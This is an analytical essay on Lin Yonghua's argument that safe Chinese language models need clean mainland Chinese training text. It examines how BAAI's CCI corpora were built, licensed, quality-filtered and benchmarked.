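# Lin Yonghua on open Chinese training data and model safety

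## Lin Yonghua's argument that safe models need clean Chinese text

Lin Yonghua (林咏华) is a Chinese computer engineer. She is vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* calls government-sponsored. She joined BAAI from IBM, where she was director of IBM Research China and a Distinguished Engineer, according to the speaker page of PyTorch Day China, a developers' conference. The page also lists her as chair of an international standards group on evaluating large models. 高 (2026), who interviewed her in October 2026 for the financial news site Caijing in *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, gives the same BAAI post and names her as the initiator of FlagOS, open software for running AI models on chips from different makers.

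BAAI publishes Chinese text for training language models, chiefly the Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI) series. In 2023 Lin argued that a model gets its values from its training text, so a safe Chinese model needs clean Chinese text. She also wanted the expensive groundwork shared so that each company would not have to repeat it.

### How a model takes up its training text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its developers first assemble a corpus, a large collection of text that today often runs to trillions of tokens. They then pretrain the model on this corpus, which is the first and largest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows slightly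 more probable. Over the whole corpus, the program minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Someone who types a question into it may get more questions back, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning, a much shorter round of training on requests paired with good answers, turns the base model into one that replies. ChatGPT is a tuned model. Lin likes to compare pretraining to an undergraduate degree, further training on specialist text to graduate school, and instruction tuning to the induction course for a job.

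Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that an American non-profit collects by automatic crawling.

Training text shapes a model's values because of the training objective. A base model is trained to minimize its average error in predicting the next token, and that average makes no distinction between facts and slurs. If abuse often follows the name of some group in the corpus, the model will learn to assign a high probability to abuse after that name. How often a pattern recurs therefore matters more than whether a single vile page got in.

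### The lecture of June 2023

Lin made this argument on 20 June 2023 at East China Normal University in Shanghai, in a public lecture series run by the newspaper Wenhui Bao. 李 (2023) edited the printed version, *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落*. Safety was only part of her subject. She had watched the 2010s boom in computer vision companies collapse, and wanted to know how to keep the boom in large models from collapsing too. Much of her answer concerned the base model, which she considered as important to AI as the central processor is to a computer.

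Lin argued that whether a model's output is wholesome, unbiased and free of ethical problems depends largely on the base model, which acquires human values from its training text. Developers in China and abroad usually take that text from Common Crawl. Very little of Common Crawl is Chinese, and Lin said that only 17 percent of the sites behind the Chinese part are in mainland China. She treated this as a risk. BAAI had therefore trained its own models on Chinese text it had been collecting since 2019, more than 99 percent of it from mainland sites. She considered the content of those sites more reliable and trustworthy because they all have an ICP filing, the registration that mainland law requires of websites hosted there.

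She also had reasons beyond safety for caring so much about the base model, and the first was cost. A model with 30 billion parameters cost about 20 million yuan (roughly 2.8 million dollars at the time), including data, computing, evaluation and staff, and one with more than 100 billion cost upwards of 40 million. Computing alone for the 30-billion model cost 100,000 yuan a day. In an interview published the following month by 腾讯科技 (2023), Tencent's technology news desk, she compared a large model in training to a ship too big to turn. The choice and proportions of the data have to be right at the start, because the results take two or three months to show and restarting is ruinously expensive. This is a good practical argument for cleaning text early, whatever one's views on values.

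Lin's argument also concerned licences. Of 39 open language models released outside China between January and May 2023, she counted 16 that a company could put straight to commercial use. Of 11 Chinese models, she counted only one, a chat model. Only two of the Chinese releases were base models, Fudan University's MOSS and Tsinghua University's CPM-Bee, and Lin told Tencent's interviewer that neither allowed commercial use. A firm that wanted to build on a Chinese base model would have to train its own, and if every firm did so, the country would pay for the same computing, data and electricity many times over. She proposed that non-profit bodies release base models, datasets and tools under licences that allow commercial use. BAAI had just released such a model, Aquila, so she was also making a case for her own institute's product, though the point about duplicated spending holds regardless.

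At the same event, an audience member asked whether companies might pool their money instead. According to 文汇报 (2023), Lin answered that most industries could find eight to ten similar firms willing to fund a shared model, and that the hard part would be agreeing on how to divide the benefits.

Her remaining reason was that much of the knowledge written in Chinese, she said, cannot be brought into a model by translation and has to be in the training text itself. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), who are not from BAAI, share the worry about supply, writing in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* that a shortage of high-quality Chinese datasets often holds Chinese models back. The Next Web (2026) cited an estimate by the web survey firm W3Techs that 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese and nearly half is in English, and added that platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside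 developers. Much of what people in China write is therefore missing from any corpus built on the open web, mainland or not.

### What an ICP filing can vouch for

The weak step in the safety argument is inferring the quality of a site's text from the site's location. An ICP filing records who runs a website and under which domain. The operator submits those details through the hosting company and displays the filing number at the foot of the page. Nobody reads the articles first. Caijing's site, for example, displays a filing number below the interview by 高, followed by a telephone number and an e-mail address for reporting illegal or harmful content, which the site would hardly need if the filing vouched for the content.

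The proxy still has some value. A filed site has an identifiable owner, and the authorities can fine the owner or shut down the site, so the owner has a motive to remove what the law forbids. Chinese-language gambling and pornography sites, which are illegal in the mainland, have a strong reason to use servers elsewhere, so a rule that admits only mainland sites probably excludes many of them. Filing may therefore be decent evidence that a page is lawful (what mainland law forbids includes political speech, which belongs in the discussion of harm filtering). But it is poor evidence that a page is true, fair or up to date, because a filed site can carry a quack remedy or a forum full of insults as easily as an unfiled one.

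The 17 percent figure is a share of sites, so it doesn't show how much of the text comes from the mainland. If, to use invented numbers, 17 mainland sites held 100 pages each and 83 foreign sites held 5 each, about four-fifths of the pages would come from the mainland. The real share of pages could just as easily be below 17 percent. Lin's figure of over 99 percent for BAAI's corpus seems to measure text, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Neither measures how many pages are harmful. The sites outside the mainland include newspapers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore as well as any spam, so calling the whole group a risk assumes what the argument has to prove.

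It would help to draw random pages from filed and unfiled Chinese sites and have readers mark the harmful ones without knowing which kind of site each page came from. A better but much more expensive test would be to pretrain two models of the same size on the two kinds of text and compare what they write. Lin offered neither in the lecture. The one result she gave for BAAI's text was about capability. She said the institute's chat model, AquilaChat, had scored best in its latest evaluation with about half the training data of other models. The evaluation came from FlagEval, BAAI's own testing platform, which she brought up because, she said, training has to keep hold of both data and evaluation.

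Her reasons also conflict. If Chinese text is scarce and translation cannot replace it, then a rule that excludes most of the world's Chinese-language sites also excludes knowledge she wants the model to have. Her remarks on hallucination, the fluent invention of falsehoods, add to the problem. She said training text may contain errors, or statements from twenty or thirty years ago that are no longer true, but she thought hallucination more often occurs because the text lacks the relevant information. Cleaning helps with the first cause, though an ICP filing does not, since pages on filed sites also become outdated. The second, more common cause calls for more text, and for serious uses such as medicine or law she recommended connecting the model to an outside store of facts.

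None of this challenges her premise that training text shapes a model's leanings, which has support from very different sources. 李 (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences library, wrote in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* that the political stance of a model's answers depends mainly on its corpus, and concluded that Chinese corpora must keep to a correct political direction. The premise alone does not determine whose values a clean corpus should carry.

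### What later tuning can change

Lin didn't want to leave a model's values to instruction tuning. If tuning could correct any base model, the contents of the corpus would matter much less. She told 腾讯科技 that she had been wondering how to instil truth, goodness and beauty while training the base model, instead of relying on alignment at the end, but she described no method. Her own practice still gives tuning a considerable role. BAAI tuned its chat model after pretraining, then red-teamed the best version by having people who had not worked on the model play users and ask it malicious or tricky questions. In the discussion after the lecture, she conceded that Chinese models still mostly depended on people to train them into shape.

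By the summer of 2023, many groups had tuned open base models to imitate ChatGPT, and some announced that they had matched it. In *基座模型训练中的数据与模型架构*, from that summer, 颜, 高 and colleagues (2023) observed that such models came close on certain tests but remained behind in knowledge and reasoning, and took this as a reason to study pretraining more closely. This supports Lin's claim that a model's knowledge comes from its base. It supports her argument about safety less strongly, because it is easier to change how a model responds late in training than to teach it facts. A few thousand examples of polite refusal can change how a model answers a dangerous request while leaving most of what it absorbed in pretraining in place. Users can sometimes still retrieve that material with a cleverly worded prompt, and anyone who holds the model's weights can train the refusals away.

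This last point makes her argument stronger than she claimed. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers controls the tuning and can add filters, but a laboratory that releases a base model controls neither, because other developers tune it, perhaps badly. For publishers of open models, such as BAAI, choosing the training text is therefore one of the few ways to make the models safer. Whether cleaning the text works well enough to justify the cost is a separate, empirical question.

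In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (林, 2025), the political scientist Lin Tao finds Chinese training data too scarce, too poor and too scattered, and partly blames regulation. Lin Tao agrees with Lin Yonghua that research institutes should publish open datasets, but recommends that regulators treat training data leniently and model output strictly. If output can be checked reliably, this policy is less wasteful, because it does not discard scarce text on suspicion.

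### Her statements since 2023

Lin mostly used "safety" to mean lawful and decent output. When asked in the Tencent interview whether it was time to slow the development of large models, she said that Chinese ones in particular were not yet powerful enough to need it, and that slowing down too soon might itself produce a bubble. She said regulation should instead address how people use the models.

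Her later public appearances deal largely with chips. On 7 June 2025 she gave a keynote on open software that lets a model run on any maker's hardware, listed as PyTorch Day China's *Running Large Models on Any AI Chip* (2025). On 12 October 2026 she addressed university teachers from more than thirty countries in Beijing. 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026) reported her argument that about 70 percent of the computing power fit for AI is in a few regions, and that open software can help teachers and developers elsewhere catch up. In the interview with Caijing, which followed a conference on 17 October, she complained that model companies used to need a separate team for every chip they wanted to support. She said a small community team can now adapt one model to 12 chips, which spares the industry from reinventing the wheel. She had used the same phrase in 2023 about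 companies that each train their own base model.

Lin still argues against duplicated work, but she now applies the argument to the software beneath base models rather than to the models themselves. When she discussed openness in 2023, she spoke of saving Chinese companies money, and by 2026 she had begun to speak of access for developing countries. She did not discuss training data or model safety in the Caijing interview, so she neither repeated nor withdrew what she had said about mainland text.

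On *CCI Data*, the Hugging Face page for its first CCI corpus, BAAI gave much the same reasoning as Lin. It said that popular public datasets carry quality and security risks, so it had turned to trustworthy sites in mainland China. The Hugging Face source list for CCI 4.0, released in 2025, includes Nemotron-CC, a large English collection made from Common Crawl, and the simplified-Chinese part of HPLT 2.0, which a European project extracted from general web archives.

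## How the CCI corpora were assembled and opened

BAAI was already giving away Chinese text before Lin's lecture. BAAI (2022) put the full size of an earlier corpus, WuDaoCorpora, at more than 5 TB, reduced from 100 TB of raw web pages. It released 200 GB of this, about 4 percent. BAAI crawled some of the text itself and got some from institutions that it did not name. The material included news, encyclopedias, forums, blogs and academic papers. BAAI chose pages by how much of each page consisted of words and whether the page's code was intact. Neither criterion depends on where a site is hosted, which Lin later treated as a sign of reliable text.

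The CCI series began five months after the lecture. BAAI gives most of the dates and sizes below on its Hugging Face pages. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the newest version, gives the 1 TB figure for CCI 3.0. Lin is the paper's last author.

| Corpus | Released | Size | Stated source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCI 1.0 | 29 November 2023 | 104 GB | Trustworthy sites in mainland China |
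| CCI 2.0 | 26 April 2024 | 501 GB | "Trusted sources" |
| CCI 3.0 | Late September 2024 | About 1 TB | "Trusted sources" |
| CCI 3.0-HQ | Late September 2024 | 500 GB | The higher-scoring part of CCI 3.0 |
| CCI 4.0 | June 2025 | About 35 TB | Existing open datasets and text from Chinese organisations |

### The first three versions

The text of CCI 1.0 dates from January 2001 to November 2023. BAAI left the word "mainland" out of its descriptions of later versions. It described the second version only as reliable data from trusted sources (BAAI, 2024) and repeated the phrase for the third in *CCI3 Data*. BAAI may simply have shortened the description. But *CCI3.0-HQ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists social media and blogs among the raw material for CCI 3.0, and a site where anyone can post is trustworthy in a weaker sense than a newspaper.

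On Hugging Face, BAAI does not name the sites behind CCI 1.0 and 2.0, or any company or official body that helped to collect the text. Wang and colleagues do not name any for CCI 3.0 either. Users cannot work out the sites for themselves, because the records in CCI 1.0 and 2.0 have no field for a web address. Each record in CCI 1.0 has an identifying code, a title and the text, and each record in CCI 2.0 has only the code and the text. CCI 2.0 contains 178,959,936 records, with an average length of about 3,000 bytes, or roughly a thousand Chinese characters. The one that BAAI prints as a sample is about how Shandong province matches the money its universities raise, and it reads like a government notice or a newspaper report of one.

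### What went into CCI 4.0

For CCI 4.0, Liu and colleagues mostly merged datasets that other groups had already cleaned. The 22.5 TB of English web text came from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, which they chose because it did well in comparative tests and was much larger than the alternatives. For the 5.2 TB of Chinese web text, they combined open Chinese datasets with the Chinese parts of multilingual ones, and chose more than ten main sources after studying how the candidates overlapped. Code, mathematics, books, encyclopedias and academic papers came from other open collections.

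Another 4.1 TB is partly machine-written. A Qwen model from Alibaba divided each document into segments and summarised each one. It then joined the summaries into a chain of thought (a written-out line of reasoning) and worked out what question the document answers. Each sample contains the question, the reasoning and the original document.

Liu and colleagues list ten Chinese web datasets that they "considered", but they may not have used them all. The licence list in BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* is a better guide to what went in. It includes the earlier CCI corpora, ChineseWebText 2.0, TeleChat-PTD, MAP-CC, WanJuan, and the Chinese parts of FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0. Of the ten candidates, only WuDaoCorpora is missing. BAAI may still have used it, because the licence list covers only the main sources, and Liu and colleagues elsewhere name WuDaoCorpora among the datasets they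 drew on.

BAAI also thanks 14 organisations for providing Chinese data: Alibaba Cloud, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Huawei, Mobvoi, Kingsoft Office, Kunlun, ModelBest, Qihoo, Meituan, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zidong Taichu, Wenge and iFLYTEK. No ministry or regulator is among them. Several of these companies sell competing language models, so their participation is some evidence that the pooling Lin called for in 2023 is possible. But BAAI doesn't disclose what each one gave, and a company could have been listed for contributing a small or unimportant dataset.

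BAAI does not seem to have released a CCI 5.0. In August 2026, *CCI4.0* was still the newest CCI series on Hugging Face, and BAAI had not changed any of its datasets since September 2025. Many of its newer collections there contain models for robots or for images and video.

### Terabytes and tokens

Liu and colleagues give the size of CCI 4.0 as roughly 35 TB in some places and as 35 trillion tokens in others. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, so if both figures were right, the average token would be one byte long. Tokens are usually several bytes long. An English token averages about four letters at one byte each, and a single Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding.

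The slip probably began in their comparison with other corpora, where they count each terabyte as a trillion tokens for several corpora but list Nemotron-CC at 22 TB and 10.4 trillion tokens. CCI 4.0 would hold about 17 trillion tokens at Nemotron-CC's ratio and about 9 trillion at four bytes per token.

The figure in terabytes is more reliable, since the ten parts that BAAI lists add up to 34.2 TB. BAAI gives the volume of the Base portion, which is everything except the synthetic reasoning, as 3,000 GB, but its parts come to about 30,000 GB, so a zero is probably missing. Liu and colleagues count 4.5 billion reasoning samples, while BAAI's documentation gives 430 million.

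### What merging does to provenance

FineWeb-2 and ChineseWebText 2.0 are both extracted from Common Crawl, whose Chinese part Lin had called a risk in 2023. HPLT describes its own collections, in 193 languages, only as web-derived. Lin's complaint was about Chinese pages, so using English text from Nemotron-CC is consistent with it, but using these Chinese sources is hard to reconcile with it. She and her co-authors don't give the share of mainland sites, mention any check of ICP filings, or explain the change. I suspect scale explains most of it. After three versions, BAAI's trusted sources had yielded about 1 TB, and CCI 4.0 has five times as much Chinese web text.

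Merging also makes it harder to recover where a page came from. Datasets drawn from the same archive contain many of the same pages, so Liu and colleagues had to find and delete near-duplicates. The usual method is MinHash, which Wang and colleagues had used for CCI 3.0. It treats each document as a set of short, overlapping runs of words or characters. A hash function turns every run into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. For two documents with sets A and B, the probability that their smallest numbers match is

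|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the share of all their runs that they have in common. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate of that share without comparing the full texts. A second pass over CCI 4.0 removed long passages that recurred word for word.

If a page was in both CCI 1.0 and an extract from Common Crawl, deduplication leaves one copy, which could have come from either source. Liu and colleagues also converted all Chinese text to simplified characters. This helps a model but removes a clue to where the text came from, because Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters.

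In CCI 1.0, the choice of sites was a safeguard applied before any filtering. CCI 4.0 relies almost entirely on quality scores and harm filters instead. The loss may be small, because a site's location reveals little about its text, and researchers can at least test a content rule on the text itself. Still, BAAI can no longer claim that somebody picked the sites, even for the text that companies supplied. A named company can answer for what it supplies, but Qihoo, for example, runs a search engine and may have supplied pages that it crawled from anywhere.

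### What "open" covers

Anyone can apply for the CCI corpora, but not anonymously. BAAI asks users of CCI 1.0 and 2.0 to register on its download site and fill in a questionnaire before their first download. To get CCI 4.0 from Hugging Face, users must log in, share their contact details and promise not to run experiments that harm human subjects. A separate CCI usage agreement also applies.

Users don't receive all 35 TB. BAAI releases only metadata and its own scores for the Nemotron-CC part because, it says, that data comes under Common Crawl's terms. Users who want the English web text, about two-thirds of the corpus, have to fetch it from Common Crawl's server. The rest is still large, and Liu and colleagues concede that the size may not suit researchers with little computing power.

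BAAI divided the Base portion into two datasets because of licensing. For the main one, it chose open sources under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. After further licence checks, which it does not describe, it added the contributors' text. HPLT's text appears alongside these sources under CC0, which waives the publisher's rights. The other dataset, called Extra, is for sources with separate or mixed terms. FineWeb-2 and WanJuan require little more than attribution. MAP-CC has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions, and it is hard to see how a filtered and merged copy would not be an altered version. Two sources listed for the synthetic reasoning, KodCode and Natural Reasoning, also forbid commercial use.

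By the labels, the main dataset passes Lin's test of immediate commercial use. A company's lawyers would have to pick through the other two.

Even a permissive dataset licence may not cover the copyright in the individual texts. If a blogger publishes an essay, a crawler copies it, HPLT extracts the text and releases it under CC0, and BAAI adds it to CCI 4.0, HPLT has given up only whatever rights it had in the collection. Neither HPLT nor BAAI can give away the blogger's copyright. ODC-BY, the licence on FineWeb-2, explicitly covers the database and not the individual items in it. Unless the blogger has agreed, whether a company may train on the essay depends on copyright law where it does the training. An April 2026 draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) proposed to widen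 fair use under copyright, and encouraged public-interest institutions to offer basic datasets as public goods. China issued the final version on 8 June.

### The Cybersecurity Association's corpus

The Cybersecurity Association of China publishes a separate series with a similar name, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*, the association's committee on AI security announced the first version on 20 December 2023, three weeks after CCI 1.0. The 120 GB version 4.0 followed on 15 September 2026 at a forum in Jinan.

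The state is openly involved in this series. According to a People's Daily report republished by 网易 as *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), the association is working under the guidance of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, which regulates the Chinese internet, and alongside the national computer emergency response centre. The association's notice, relayed in IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026), also names the companies involved: Baidu, Wenge, Kaipuyun, TRS, iFLYTEK and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Users have to register and pass verification before they can download or request the data.

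Wenge and iFLYTEK also supplied text for CCI 4.0. This is the only visible link between the two series, and they may not share any text, since the companies could have given different files to each. Neither the People's Daily nor the association mentions BAAI, and BAAI does not list the association among its contributors.

The association has stayed closer to Lin's original idea than CCI has, with a small body of text, named suppliers and a regulator watching. Each version of its basic corpus may be a new batch of similar size, since Toolnavs, an anonymous software directory and a weak source, also put version 2.0 at about 120 GB. The Chinese web text in CCI 4.0 is more than 40 times larger. At three or four bytes per token, 120 GB is 30 or 40 billion tokens, and Wang and colleagues used 100 billion just to train a small test model.

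## How text is scored for quality, and what that does for capability

Wang and colleagues trained that small model to find out whether quality filtering pays. Quality filtering removes text that is uninformative, garbled or repetitive.

### One page on its way into CCI 3.0-HQ

If a crawler collects a biology teacher's page about photosynthesis, the pipeline first checks the site against lists of unsafe domains. A parser written for that kind of source then extracts the lesson. MinHash removes near-copies of the page, and simple rules remove oddities and overly repetitive pages. Next, a classifier from an earlier dataset, ChineseWebText, estimates how likely a reliable source, such as Wikipedia or a news article, is to refer to the text. The remaining pages make up CCI 3.0.

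Wang and colleagues borrowed their definition of "high quality" for the HQ subset from FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus whose makers score pages by educational value. They had Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, rate 145,000 random pages from CCI 3.0 from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational).

Running such a large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a smaller quality classifier to predict its ratings. They started from BGE-M3, an existing model of about half a billion parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers. They left BGE-M3 unchanged and trained only a small added layer that converts those numbers into a predicted rating. The teacher's page stays if its predicted rating is at least 3. Scoring about 1.5 billion documents took 9,700 chip-hours on A100s, a rate of roughly 43 documents per second per chip.

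The FineWeb-Edu scale defines quality narrowly. It mainly rewards material for primary and middle schools, so the photosynthesis page should score well, while a court judgment or a chapter of a novel may score badly even if a model could learn a lot from it. The classifier also doesn't check facts, so a page that explains a false theory like a textbook could score as well as one that explains a true theory.

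### What the classifier loses

Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on about 14,000 pages that Qwen had also rated. Of the pages the classifier kept, 86 percent were ones Qwen had rated 3 or more. This share is the precision, P. The recall, R, is the share of Qwen's good pages that the classifier managed to keep. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier has a precision of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.53. Wang and colleagues report a recall of about 0.38, which is consistent with those figures, so the classifier misses about 62 percent of the pages that the large model rated good.

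The other error rates imply that Qwen rated about 18 percent of the test pages good, or about 180 in every 1,000. Of those 180, the classifier keeps about 68 and discards 112. It also keeps 11 weaker pages. Losing good pages matters less in English, where text is plentiful, than in Chinese, where Wang and colleagues describe it as scarce. A lower threshold would recover some of the lost pages and let in more weak ones, but they report results only for a threshold of 3.

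The classifier keeps about 8 percent of test pages, yet CCI 3.0-HQ is half the size of CCI 3.0. Either the pages it kept are more than ten times as long as the rest, or the 1.5 billion documents came from a much larger pool than the published CCI 3.0. The second explanation seems more likely to me because 1.5 billion documents of the average length of a CCI 2.0 record would take up about 4.5 TB.

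Qwen's ratings can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues had people and GPT-4 check a sample of them and found slightly over 80 percent agreement, but did not define agreement. If agreement means giving the same answer on whether a page scores at least 3, a checker who rated every page below 3 would have agreed with Qwen about 82 percent of the time.

BAAI's classifier still did better than the three alternatives, though BAAI had trained it on ratings from the same model that supplied the test answers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, trained mainly on English text, found only 2 percent of the good Chinese pages, which is decent evidence that Chinese text needs its own tools. The ChineseWebText classifier had a precision of 0.18, no better than picking pages at random. It may look worse than it is, because BAAI had already used a version of it to clean CCI 3.0.

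### An outside audit

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for junk in 11 open Chinese corpora. They sampled each corpus and built a vocabulary of its recurring strings. A language model, aided by web searches, then sorted the strings into normal text and five kinds of pollution, including pornography, gambling and meaningless fragments. The researchers counted only strings with at least three Chinese characters.

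By this measure, 0.55 percent of CCI 3.0 is polluted, the second-lowest figure of the 11 corpora. BAAI's older WuDaoCorpora had 0.50 percent, and the Chinese part of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, had 83 percent. The sorting model disagreed with human experts on nearly 3 percent of test strings, so it can't reliably rank the five cleanest corpora, which all fall between 0.50 and 0.75 percent, but the gap between them and OSCAR is too large for that disagreement to explain.

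Lin distrusts Common Crawl, and the audit also shows she was right that nobody should train on its Chinese text raw. Zhang and colleagues found 63 percent pollution in the Chinese pages of a 2023 snapshot and 80 percent in those of one from 2026. But CulturaX, a cleaned corpus derived from Common Crawl, had only 3.4 percent, so cleaning can remove most of the junk without any rule about where a site is hosted. HPLT's Chinese text, one of the sources for CCI 4.0, had 5 percent before BAAI filtered it again. Zhang and colleagues did not audit CCI 4.0 itself.

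### What the filtering gained

To measure the effect on capability, Wang and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and gave them ten multiple-choice tests. Eight are in English. The two in Chinese, C-Eval and CMMLU, use exam questions with four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25.

When the training text was all Chinese, the model trained on CCI 3.0-HQ averaged 0.350, against 0.326 for the one trained on unfiltered CCI 3.0. Models trained on two other Chinese corpora, SkyPile and WanJuan, averaged 0.330 and 0.324. In a second run, the training text was 60 percent English, 30 percent Chinese and 10 percent code, and the lead was smaller, at 0.395 against 0.388. Some narrowing was expected because only the Chinese 30 percent differed between the models.

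The gain in the Chinese-only run looks real but small. C-Eval rose from 0.294 to 0.331 and CMMLU from 0.296 to 0.328. This nearly doubles the margin over guessing, but the model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Oddly, about 70 percent of the total gain came from the English tests, especially a set of easy school science questions. This may be partly because Chinese educational pages often include English lessons. Wang and colleagues give no error margins, so the lead of 0.007 in the mixed run could be luck.

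### What CCI 4.0 changed

For CCI 4.0, Liu and colleagues added the second pass of deduplication. They also dropped Chinese pages shorter than 100 characters or longer than 20,000, and pages whose lines averaged fewer than ten characters.

They also replaced the single classifier with three. Two learned from ratings by large models, one from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the other from DeepSeek-V3, which were given different instructions. Combining the two gave a higher F1 than either alone, so each apparently found good pages that the other missed. The third is fastText, a much simpler and faster program that scores a page mostly by its words. It learned to tell 220,000 entries from Chinese instruction datasets, used as examples of good text, from random pages in the corpus. A classifier trained this way may favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

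The best evidence for these quality scores comes from Liu and colleagues, who sorted the Chinese text into 20 bands by quality and trained a separate model on each. The models' average results on the Chinese tests rose from the lowest band to the highest. This is more convincing than an F1 score because it measures the text's effect on a model, rather than whether two programs agree about the text.

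Another new step was a fluency filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is e to the power of the average prediction error that pretraining minimises. Garbled text has high perplexity, but so does unusual text. Pages about games scored highest and pages about law and government lowest, so a single cut-off would have removed mainly pages about games. Liu and colleagues instead sorted pages into 26 subject domains and removed the pages above the 99.5th percentile for perplexity in each. This avoids penalising unusual subjects, but it removes one page in 200 from every domain, however much of the domain is rubbish. In a small English test, the filter raised the average score from 29.72 to 30.02.

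### How the averages decide the winner

Liu and colleagues again trained half-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They compared CCI 4.0 with CCI 3.0-HQ and with Nemotron-CC-HQ, the highest-quality part of NVIDIA's English corpus, on nine English tests and the same two Chinese tests. The last column below is recalculated from their scores.

| Training text | English average | Chinese average | Published average | Average of all 11 tests |
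|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCI 3.0-HQ | 30.87 | 32.41 | 31.64 | 31.15 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 38.55 | 27.29 | 32.92 | 36.50 |
| CCI 4.0 | 37.89 | 28.30 | 33.09 | 36.14 |

The published figure is the midpoint between the English and Chinese averages. For CCI 4.0 it is (37.89 + 28.30) / 2, or 33.09, just ahead of Nemotron-CC-HQ. Each Chinese test therefore counts for a quarter of the result and each English test for an eighteenth. If all 11 tests count equally, Nemotron-CC-HQ scores higher than CCI 4.0, at 36.50 to 36.14.

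Giving the two languages equal weight is reasonable for a bilingual corpus. But Wang and colleagues used a plain average for CCI 3.0-HQ, whose lead holds under either method. CCI 4.0's lead is weak because it depends on the averaging method and on a single test. It beat Nemotron-CC-HQ by two points on CMMLU but trailed it slightly on C-Eval, 27.67 to 27.74, though Liu and colleagues describe it as significantly better on both.

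On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, a model trained on an English corpus matched one trained on a bilingual corpus, so scores two or three points above chance are weak evidence that a model knows Chinese. The model trained on CCI 3.0-HQ scored clearly above that level, at over 32 on both Chinese tests. Liu and colleagues attribute CCI 4.0's weaker Chinese to the training mixture, only about a fifth of which was Chinese. That is plausible, but it also means the comparison can't show whether the new Chinese text is better than the old. Testing that would require training on equal amounts of each.

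### The reasoning text and hallucination

The synthetic reasoning text made little difference to test scores. Liu and colleagues trained models on 10 billion tokens with and without it, and the published average was 30.22 with it and 30.11 without. The English average fell and the Chinese average rose, so the result again depends on the weighting. If all 11 tests count equally, adding the text lowers the average from 31.94 to 31.83. Liu and colleagues concede that the gains on reasoning tasks are inconsistent.

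They nevertheless claim that this text makes a model less likely to hallucinate. To test this, they took problems in arithmetic and code, each with one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, and measured the model's perplexity on both. The model passed a problem if the correct chain had the lower perplexity. Over 100 billion tokens of training, the pass rate rose faster for the model whose training data included the reasoning text.

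This shows that the model got better at distinguishing good reasoning from bad when given both. It doesn't show that the model generates fewer false statements, because the test doesn't require it to write anything. If the correct chain has a perplexity of 6.1 and the incorrect one 6.2, the model passes, but it might still produce a third, incorrect chain when writing its own answer. A preference for sound arithmetic also tells us little about whether the model makes up dates or medical advice. To support the claim, Liu and colleagues would have needed to have the models answer factual questions and count the false answers. The closest result they report is for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 100, meaning both models answered almost nothing correctly.

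Liu and colleagues have a better argument about the reasoning text, which is that its chains summarise existing documents, whereas a large model that makes up its own reasoning has no source to keep it accurate. Summarising probably does reduce errors in the training data, though they didn't count the errors. The approach fits less well with Lin's view in 2023 that models hallucinate mostly because they lack information, since a summary adds no information to the original document.

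### The OpenCSG criticism

Yu and colleagues, who built the rival OpenCSG corpus, called the processing of CCI data relatively coarse. They cited the CCI 3.0-HQ paper in support, which is strange because their own method is nearly the same as the one in that paper. They have a large model rate pages for educational value, train a small model on the ratings, and remove low-scoring pages. The criticism is fair for CCI 2.0 and 3.0, which they also used as raw material, but not for the HQ subset. Wang and colleagues' own results support the criticism of CCI 3.0, since further filtering improved it.

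Yu and colleagues tested the first version of their educational corpus by training one model on it and another on a random sample of the unfiltered sources. Both models had two billion parameters, four times the size of BAAI's test models. The model trained on filtered text scored higher on C-Eval and CMMLU, which supports educational filtering in general. However, they did not compare their corpus with CCI 3.0-HQ, and they lacked the computing power to test their second version. BAAI seems not to have answered the criticism. Liu and colleagues used OpenCSG's Chinese chat data as examples of good text for their fastText classifier, so each group has used the other's work to improve its corpus.

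### Whether the gains last at larger scale

Half a billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and filtering may matter less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) filtered samples of Common Crawl in five standard ways, then trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered text for varying lengths of time. Small models did best on filtered text. Models with about 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text, once training had repeated the same sample many times. Even pages with their words in random order eventually helped the larger models.

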